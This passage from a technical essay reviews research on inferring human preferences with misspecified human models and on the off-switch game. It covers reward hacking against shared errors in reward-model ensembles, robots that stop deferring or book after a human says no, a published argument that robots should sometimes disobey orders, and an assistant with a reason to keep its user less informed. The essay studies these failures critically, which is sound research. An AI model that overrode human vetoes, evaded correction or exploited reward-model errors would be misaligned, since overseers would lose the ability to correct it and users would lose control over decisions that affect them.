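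However small the error in the discount rate or the dynamics, no worst-case guarantee can put the inferred reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one. In the travel example, the changes to the detour can be made large enough to outweigh everything else, in either direction. This gives two travellers who behave identically but whose reward functions are nearly opposite at the robot's discount rate, and so almost 1 apart. The robot infers the same reward function for both travellers, and that function can't be much closer than 0.5 to both of theirs. Since almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, a guarantee of 0.5 is hardly better than picking a reward function at random.

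Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose policy differs very slightly, in any way, from the model's prediction. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can then guarantee any distance below 1. The hotel example shows why. With β = 1, Alice picks the quiet room 50.25% of the time if she prefers it by 0.01 units, and 49.75% of the time if she prefers the central room by 0.01 units. A change of half a percentage point in her behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference.

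This is less serious than it sounds because STARC ignores the size of a preference. If Rob books the wrong room here, Alice loses a hundredth of a unit. Skalse and Abate agree that very small reward functions are not much of a concern, but point out that setting a minimum size does not restore the guarantee, because a reward function can be large overall while the part that affects behaviour is tiny. Even then, the choice of policy makes little difference to the reward. A person who cares a lot but chooses erratically is a more worrying case, because a preference of 1 unit with β = 0.01 produces exactly the same behaviour as a preference of 0.01 units with β = 1.

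All these results concern the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower set of candidate reward functions might exclude the bad pairs. It is hard to narrow the set without also excluding the true reward function.

### When a better model gives a better answer

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

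The proof relies on a hypothetical person who strongly tends to choose exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, while very similar actions remain improbable. Because this tendency covers only a tiny fraction of the possible actions, it hardly changes her behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, and look for an assumption that excludes them.

The assumption they choose is *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate won't make her switch to vanilla. If both the person and the model satisfy this condition with strength *c*, then

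$$\text{average squared error in the reward parameters} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times D(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model}),$$

where *D* is the KL divergence from the person's behaviour to the model's prediction for her true reward, averaged over the situations she visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

They also bound the divergence itself for particular errors, including wrong dynamics and wrong discount rates. These bounds are linear in the error but can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 10 nats. In the polite Alice example, a divergence of 0.58 nats was enough to reverse Rob's conclusion.

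The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the bounds. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal past pools of lava or stop at a waypoint worth 1 unit, and 30% of moves went astray. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. When the person was overconfident about her control or short-sighted about rewards, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

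Hong and colleagues then collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people. In the game, a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and shifted the learner's human model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the model did.

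Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object that it measures error as the straight-line distance between parameters, which can be tiny for reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders, and that it leaves open whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

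The two sets of results are compatible, though. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to find a single number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate's examples require adjusting the reward for each move separately, and a single unknown number doesn't allow for rewards of 90 and −100 that nearly cancel. So an agent that knows almost everything about what a person wants can probably tolerate a somewhat inaccurate human model. An agent that starts out very uncertain about what she wants has less protection against such inaccuracy, and the case for deference is about this kind of agent.

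Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which Skalse and Abate describe in their longer 2024 paper, support both sides: wrong human models caused large errors, and better models reduced them. (Learning the human model from data might seem the natural way to improve it, but this has difficulties of its own, including an impossibility theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann.)

### Wrong beliefs about the options

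The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options the person had, so the learner needs the correct set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when that set is wrong. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a customer buys the expensive one in flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

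Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds with lava. Each person showed the best route from a list of options, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different list. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward this robot lost compared with one that knew the real list, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

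| The robot's list, compared with the person's | Was the best route on the person's list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot did. The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 have opposite signs because swapping the person's list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, provided she would show the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. The robot's confidence also erred in opposite directions, too high when it left options out and too low when it added them.

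The last row is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose she has only two routes, both long and through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains her route and several shorter, safer ones, but not the one she rejected, so the robot infers that she prefers long routes through lava. The largest regret in this group was 24.7.

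Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming that people had many options. This advice is sensible, but they drew most of the option lists at random, and the one realistic bias they tested is a counterexample. They simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, while the robot's list also included a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The regret was 0.666 even though the robot's list was longer.

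### Reward models that share a mistake

Chatbot developers also use a human model. They typically show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the answers. They usually calculate the probability of each answer with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

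One natural defence is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested such ensembles. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on both tasks for which the paper reports this comparison.

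Chatbots and summarisers did better with an ensemble of five reward models than with a single one, and better still if the five came from different pretraining runs. But some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble made them. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. In one case, all the reward models gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

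Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of *J* judges makes an error *c* that they all share, plus an independent error *u* of its own. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The error that judges share does not affect how much they disagree. If five judges have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.04, their disagreement is 0.032 and the variance of their average error is about 1. Five other judges with no shared error and an individual variance of 1 disagree 25 times as much, but the variance of their average error is only 0.2. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore choose the less accurate panel.

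Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can solve this using the scores alone. If any part of the shared error is reclassified as real quality, every judge's score stays the same, so the scores can't show which description is correct. The shared error is therefore unidentifiable. Five reward models trained on polite Alice's answers could all predict that she likes the suggestions, but their agreement would be no evidence that she does.

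In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This may exaggerate the overlap, because the errors were measured against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error the four share. A second test used maths problems with known answers. Panels of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. But averaging all five scores found a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidate answers.

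Training against an ensemble exploits the errors its members share more than picking from a fixed set of answers does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve maths problems, with the judgements of several other models as its reward. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Much the same happened with a single evaluator.

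In these maths experiments, an answer key exposed the shared error. Afrin and Shihab's result means that exposing such an error requires something outside the ensemble, and there is no answer key for most of what people want. They compared two judges from different model families as possible substitutes. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

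## How a wrong model removes the reason to defer

A robot in the off-switch game never loses by letting a rational human decide. But people sometimes veto actions they would have liked, so a robot that allows for this has to weigh the benefit lost to mistaken vetoes against the harm prevented by correct ones. It can do this only using its own beliefs about what the human wants and how reliable she is. A wrong model of the human can distort both beliefs, so the robot may stop deferring just when it most needs correcting.

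### Confident robots and noisy humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so, which makes it irresponsible to show her a big red off switch.

To study less extreme cases, they replaced the rational human in the game with a Boltzmann-rational one, who approves an action worth *U* with probability

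$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}.$$

As before, a higher β means a more reliable person. (The paper uses the reciprocal.) If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of acting and switching off is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \, P(\text{correction}).$$

A correction is a human decision that overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because corrections depend on *U*. It is the robot's uncertainty about *U*, σ², multiplied by the average of π′(*U*), the rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The robot therefore loses its reason to defer if it becomes sure enough of *U*, or if it believes that the human's decisions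 depend little on *U*.

In the hotel example, Rob believes that the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. If she is Boltzmann-rational, he stops deferring when β falls to about 0.15, at which point she would veto 18% of hotels worth 10 units to her. In Russell's original version, where the belief runs from −40 to 60, Rob is much less sure that she wants the hotel, so he goes on deferring until she would veto 44% of such hotels.

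A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to gain by deferring to someone who sometimes makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues proved a version of this for robots that learn from a person's stated preferences, and ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. This is good advice, but their proof assumes that the robot starts with the right prior and knows how noisy the person is, and they leave the effect of the prior to future work.

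A misspecified robot can keep track of its uncertainty and still stop deferring. For example, polite Alice dislikes Rob's restaurant suggestions but accepts 70% of them. Rob's model assumes she accepts 90% of suggestions if she likes them and 20% if she doesn't. A table is worth 1 to her if she likes the restaurant and −1 if she doesn't. At even odds, Rob's model puts the value of deferring at 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 and the value of reserving without asking at 0, so he asks. Under his model, a refusal divides the odds that she likes the suggestions by 8. Once the odds pass 8 to 1, a single refusal would no longer change his decision, and his model values reserving without asking above deferring.

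At Alice's average rate of acceptance, Rob reaches that point after about five suggestions. After she has accepted 14 of 20, he values reserving outright at 1.00 and deferring at 0.90. Reserving outright is actually worth −1 to her, and deferring is worth −0.7, because she would say yes 70% of the time and stay at home the other 30%.

### Mistaken vetoes against correct ones

Rob's beliefs needn't be bell-shaped, and Alice's mistakes needn't follow the Boltzmann formula. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and describe the robot's decision with five numbers:

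- *p*, the probability that the action is good for the human
- *G*, its average value if it is good
- *H*, the average harm if it is bad
- *a*, the probability that she approves a good action
- *v*, the probability that she vetoes a bad one

Deferring is then worth *paG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)*H*, and acting without asking is better exactly when

$$p\,(1-a)\,G > (1-p)\,v\,H.$$

The left side is the benefit the robot expects to lose to mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the harm it expects correct vetoes to prevent. Mistaken approvals can shrink the right side, but they can't make deferring worse than acting, because the robot would have acted anyway. So if Rob knew Alice's only fault was saying yes to be polite, he would have no reason to bypass her. He bypasses her because his model also includes people who refuse 10% of the suggestions they like.

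Wängberg and colleagues model a mistake as a rational choice by someone who, for that one decision, wants the opposite of what the human wants. Benavoli and colleagues find this artificial, because confused people rarely aim for the worst outcome. But when there are only two options, aiming for the worst outcome leads to the same choice as picking the wrong option by mistake.

### A misleading answer about the hotel

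Neth applies this kind of reasoning to the hotel. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability *e*, whether or not she wants the hotel. Rob might mishear her over a bad line, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, which is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't. If he defers, he books a hotel she wants unless the answer is misleading, and one she doesn't want only if it is. Deferring is therefore worth

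$$0.9\,(1-e) \times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,e \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41e.$$

Booking outright is worth 40 whatever *e* is. Deferring is worth less than that once *e* exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking.

The threshold is low because asking gains little even without mistaken vetoes. One time in ten, a veto is needed, and a correct one saves Alice 5 units on average. In the other nine, she loses an average of 45 if the veto is mistaken. In Russell's original version, where Rob is only 60% sure that she wants the hotel, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e* and booking is worth 10, so he keeps asking until *e* reaches 31%. For any *e* above zero, Neth can construct a case in which Rob is confident enough to stop asking.

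The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Neth's Alice is as likely to give a misleading answer about a hotel worth 80 units as about one worth 1. A Boltzmann-rational Alice makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, and Rob would go on deferring to her until about 8% of her answers were wrong. (The formula with five numbers misses this. It is exact only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is.)

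One could program Rob to treat every answer as reliable. Neth doubts that this would work, because an agent that can't imagine people misleading it would be bad at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and companies would be unlikely to deploy it. The designers would also be deliberately giving Rob a misspecified model. Rob would defer, but he would take every yes from Alice as proof that she wanted what she agreed to, even when she was only being polite.

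### Hearing no and booking anyway

Neth's example satisfies all the conditions of the theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker, yet Rob won't defer. This is because deferring involves more than learning. If Rob defers, he hears Alice's answer but also gives up the option of booking after she says no.

Suppose that *e* is 2%. Deferring is worth 39.68, and booking outright is worth 40. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is also worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. After a no, he is 84% sure that she doesn't want the hotel, in which case booking would lose 5 on average. But there is a 16% chance that she does want it, in which case booking would gain 45 on average. Booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, so he books.

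This is asking without complying, and Neth calls it "cold comfort". (He also describes agents that would rather not hear the answer at all.)

If Rob's beliefs are right, ignoring Alice gains her 0.32 units on average. Suppose instead that the value of such hotels to her actually ranges from −40 to 60. Booking outright then gets her 10 units on average, while deferring would get her about 17.5, even with 2% of her answers misleading. Rob's choice loses her about 7.5 units, and he can't detect the mistake from his own calculation because he still calculates a gain of 0.32.

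### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

However, if Rob's beliefs are reasonable and Alice does sometimes say no to hotels she would love, overruling her helps her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument precisely, then examines what happens to it when the robot's model is wrong.

In their set-up, a human supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its measurable features, and only the human knows the weights. Her orders are Boltzmann-rational, so she usually asks for a good action but not always the best one. The robot infers the weights from all her orders so far. The simulations used 10 actions and 10 features, with random weights and features, and β was 0.5 in the notation used here.

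*Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the human can expect from the robot compared with one that follows every order. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the model is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights has an advantage of at least zero in every round. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, its advantage rises towards the maximum, and its obedience falls until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The robot eventually gains more by disobeying an erratic human than a careful one, but it takes longer to reach that gain because the erratic human's orders reveal less about the weights.

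This is a serious argument for disobedience. People give bad orders when they are tired, hurried or very young, and a robot that knew what they wanted but carried out the bad order anyway would not be very helpful. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the guarantee depends on the robot having the correct posterior. A robot with a wrong prior or reward model can make things worse each time it departs from an order. Neth similarly replies to the case for Rob that ignoring Alice's veto looks sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable and terrible if it isn't. Neth gives the example of a robot that plans to stop climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange, and is confident that people won't mind. Deference was attractive because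 nobody knew how to write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard.

### Missing features, surplus features and the wrong β

Milli and colleagues tested several wrong models. In most tests they used a robot that makes a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that it ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable.

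A wrong β doesn't change this robot's behaviour, because only the scale of the estimated weights is wrong. But it can change the behaviour of a fully Bayesian robot, for which β also determines how strongly the human's orders count relative to the prior. If that robot overestimates how erratic the human is, it will stick to its prior for too long. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the cruder estimate to the method that would be optimal if the model were right.

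Extra features do little harm. A robot that considers features the human doesn't care about obeys more than it would with the right model, and its advantage still rises to the maximum as it learns that those features don't matter.

Missing features are the dangerous case, because the robot then obeys less than it should. Its advantage can be negative, which means the human would be better off with a robot that always obeys. Part of the reason is that a robot of this kind only follows an order if some set of weights would make it the best choice. Suppose that Rob scores hotels only on how quiet and how central they are. Of three hotels, one is best on both counts, one is worst on both, and the third is exactly halfway between. If Alice likes quiet and central rooms, she should want the first, and if she hates them, she should want the second. No weights make the third hotel the favourite.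 If she orders it because it takes dogs, Rob will book a different one, however many times she repeats the order.

Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards too many features. That is cheap protection against leaving out dogs, provided that somebody thought of dogs.

### A trial period of ten orders

They also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. If its list of features is adequate, a maximum-likelihood robot should follow almost any order if it is the first one it receives, since some set of weights will usually explain a single order. So the robot starts with a trial period in which it obeys ten orders regardless of its own judgement. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would have refused too many of them, it concludes that its model is inadequate and stays obedient. Otherwise it starts to use its own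 judgement.

In the simulations, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. The check relies on a peculiarity of the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple check for a fully Bayesian robot.

Carey objects that a system which guards against some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when it has another kind. Polite Alice is an example. The trial period tests whether some set of wants could explain each order, and some set always explains hers, since anyone who liked a suggestion would say yes and anyone who disliked it would say no. Rob would therefore pass the trial and begin overruling her after the tenth suggestion.

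Carey's broader complaint is that people want an off switch in case everything else has failed, including the robot's model of them, so it is strange if the switch works only when that model is right. Carey gives examples of games in which a robot with a sign error in its reward function ignores the order to shut down. Milli and colleagues don't really disagree about what robots should do now. They want robots to err on the side of obedience, though they would like them eventually to decide for themselves which orders to follow.

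Another approach, from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, is to choose a human model that leaves the human more influence. In their block-building example, a robot that models the human as building alone can at most double its odds on the structure she wants, because her most informative move is also one of two equally good moves for the other structure. A robot that treats her moves as hints has no such limit.

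Critics have worried that such a robot will go wrong if the human isn't hinting. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot will at least respond more to what the human does, whether or not its model is accurate. They prove their results only for tasks in which one move can identify the goal. A robot that responded more strongly to everything Alice did would presumably also read more into her polite acceptances.

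### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

A correct model doesn't guarantee deference either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot and a rational human who share a goal and understand the game perfectly, but have different information. Even then, the robot sometimes does best by acting without asking.

In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

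| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user on version 1.0 says no, because the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user on version 2.0 says yes, because it is worth 2. Their average payoff over the four cases is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, so she still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do.

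They also prove that the robot can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's. The original off-switch game is one such case, because the human knows *U* and the robot has no information that she lacks. Cooperative games of that kind include the human's knowledge of her own wants but not the robot's knowledge of the world. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes both, with a human who privately knows what she wants and an AI that privately knows how good its proposals are.

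The obvious remedy is to let the assistant tell the user which kind of code it has. She can then make every decision, and the average payoff rises to 2. But partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In some games that Garber and colleagues construct, allowing the robot one additional message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the human more information can have a similar effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If she knows the whole number, it runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

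Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Better information can make the outcome worse for such a user, so an assistant acting in her interests could have a reason to keep her less informed. Keeping her less informed would violate the third condition for keeping a human in the loop, which rules out misleading the person who might press the switch.

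Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like these arise in practice, and in the file example the user is better off because the assistant didn't ask. They worry about cases in which the payoffs leave out something she cares about. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 also wipes her photographs, making the true payoff there −10 instead of −1. The assistant still uses the old figure, so it runs legacy code without asking, and the average payoff is −0.5. If it had always asked, a user who knew about the photographs would have refused every time and lost nothing.

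## Whether a wider prior can express the doubt that the model is wrong

Rob misjudges Alice because his model omits the possibility that people accept things out of politeness. The obvious fix is to add it. On this view, doubting the model only means being unsure which of several models is right, and Bayes' rule already handles that. Misspecification would then be parameter uncertainty missing from the prior, and a wide enough prior would restore the case for deference.

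### The orthodox reply

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone with a serious doubt about a human model can describe how the model might be wrong. Alice might be polite, for example.
2. One can turn that description into a hypothesis by stating how probable each of her actions would be if it were true.
3. The agent can give the new hypothesis a positive prior probability.
4. Bayes' rule then shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis predicts her best, so the agent corrects its own model as the data come in.

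The statistician Dennis Lindley defended this position in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. He said that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if someone has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, statisticians will add it to the list.

Much work on human models takes this approach. A *mixture model* allows for several types of people, such as polite ones and blunt ones. A *hierarchical model* treats the settings of the human model, such as how polite Alice is, as unknowns with their own prior. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again, which lets a machine infer someone's goal even from actions that fail to reach it. Richer models can help a lot, as allowing for hyperbolic discounting did with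 the procrastinating Alice.

### Polite Alice under a wider model

Suppose Rob's designers add the hypothesis that Alice dislikes the suggestions but accepts 70% of them anyway. She accepts 14 of the first 20, as before. Compared with the old favourite, "likes them and accepts 90%", the new hypothesis predicts this record better by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{14}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{6} \approx 22.$$

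With equal priors on all three hypotheses, Rob is now 96% sure, correctly, that she dislikes the suggestions. Even if the designers give the politeness hypothesis a prior a thousand times smaller than that of the previously favoured hypothesis, the two become equally probable after about 45 suggestions.

So far the orthodox reply works. But Rob got the right answer partly because his designers left out the possibility that Alice enjoys the restaurants but is busy three nights in ten. In that case she would like the suggestions and accept 70% of them. If we add this possibility and give all four equal priors, the results after 20 suggestions are as follows.

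| Hypothesis | How well it predicts the record, relative to the old favourite | Rob's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Likes them, accepts 90% | 1 | 2.3% |
| Dislikes them, accepts 20% | 0.0002 | Under 0.001% |
| Dislikes them, accepts 70% | 22 | 48.9% |
| Likes them, accepts 70% | 22 | 48.9% |

The last two hypotheses will always fit the data equally well. Whether Alice likes the suggestions is now unidentifiable, so the prior alone determines what Rob ends up believing about it.

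Rob no longer has false confidence, but he has also lost his reason to ask. If Alice accepts 70% of suggestions whether she likes them or not, her answer carries no more information than the coin flip in the off-switch game. With a table still worth 1 or −1 to her, Rob now values reserving without asking at 0.023 and deferring at 0.020. The difference is tiny, but it wrongly favors not asking.

A hierarchical model can do worse. Suppose Rob knows neither acceptance rate and assumes only that Alice accepts suggestions more often if she likes them than if she doesn't. At the start, he considers all pairs of rates that satisfy this condition equally probable, and he considers her equally likely to like or dislike the suggestions. This prior seems modest, and it includes the truth. After 14 acceptances in 20, Rob is 68% sure that she likes the suggestions, because the prior makes high acceptance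 rates more probable if she likes them. With unlimited data, his belief settles at 70%. He then values reserving outright at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and deferring at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so he reserves without asking.

A different kind of evidence would help. Suppose Rob occasionally suggests the restaurant that gave Alice food poisoning, and she accepts it 70% of the time too. Rob learns that she accepts 70% of what she dislikes. Since she accepts what she likes more often than that, he gradually becomes sure that she dislikes the ordinary suggestions as well. The wider prior succeeds here, but its success depends on two assumptions that Rob didn't learn from her acceptances: that nobody wants to go back to the place that poisoned them, and that people say yes more often to what they like.

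### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Rob will always need some assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is then *p*(*R*). They assume that the agent knows the whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. They then ask whether the agent can infer *R* from the policy.

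It can't. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward function. In Bayesian terms,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

so the human model is undefined until someone supplies *P*(*p*), a prior over the ways people go wrong. Without such a prior, an agent that tries to play safe can't do well either. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

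This problem is worse than the familiar ambiguity of IRL. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies people who behave optimally. A learner can identify such a person's reward function, up to harmless changes such as rescaling, by watching her in well-chosen environments. If she may be irrational in an unknown way, more environments may not help, because each candidate reward function can be paired with a planner that explains her behaviour in all of them.

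Scientists face a similar problem and usually solve it with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity. Physicists prefer the version without angels, but the choice has little practical effect because both versions make the same predictions. The choice matters much more when the theories are about preferences. One explanation of Alice's behaviour may be that she would rather not drink coffee but can't help it. Another, suggested by a commenter on the post, may be that she would love heroin and avoids it by mistake. Both can fit everything she does, but a machine trying to help her would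 act very differently depending on which one it adopted.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations are then close to the simplest possible:

- She wants nothing, and does what she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
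- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails.

Each needs a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. Any other complete explanation also has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. If the correct explanation is some planner *p* with some reward function *R*, reversing both gives a person who wants the opposite of what Alice wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. This person behaves just like Alice, and her program is longer only by the code for two minus signs.

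The claim about the reversed explanation is the best-supported part of the result, since it assumes only a programming language in which operations like negation are short. One could design a language in which the correct explanation had the shortest program, but only by already knowing which explanation was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much longer than the absurd ones, because of the details it would have to contain. In one experiment on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to specify how large such effects are and whom they affect.

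The theorem still applies if we ask Alice what she really wants, because her answer is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. They hope that a small set of *normative assumptions* would let a machine infer the rest from data. People must already share such assumptions, which they didn't get from observation alone, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. One candidate is that people say yes more often to what they like. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, is more pessimistic. He thinks that assuming a person has a utility function at all is already a normative choice, and a false one, because some values have no common measure.

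Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe how that assumption can mislead a learner. Chatbot developers usually make people choose between two answers. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may choose differently on different days. A learner that assumes she can rank everything will treat these changes as mistakes. Widening the prior to include more kinds of mistakes would not correct this, because every hypothesis would still assume that she can rank everything.

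The theorem therefore rules out learning wants from behaviour alone, but it leaves open how hard the missing assumptions are to find. Paul Christiano, in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, suggests that they are very hard to find. He thinks that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, finding any reasonable approximation to what she wants is a wide open problem. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her, mistakes included, so the usual method of making a model more accurate is not enough. To do better than she does, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A simple model of errors is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that it is good enough for designing a city or running a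 company.

### "Something else"

The orthodox reply also has trouble with its first step, because a designer can only add possibilities that somebody has thought of. In the same 1962 discussion, the statistician Leonard Savage answered that one can always complete the list with a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something else", which is true if all the others are false. It has a probability like any other hypothesis, though perhaps a vague one.

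George Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Nobody can give that probability, and without it Bayes' rule can't update the catch-all hypothesis.

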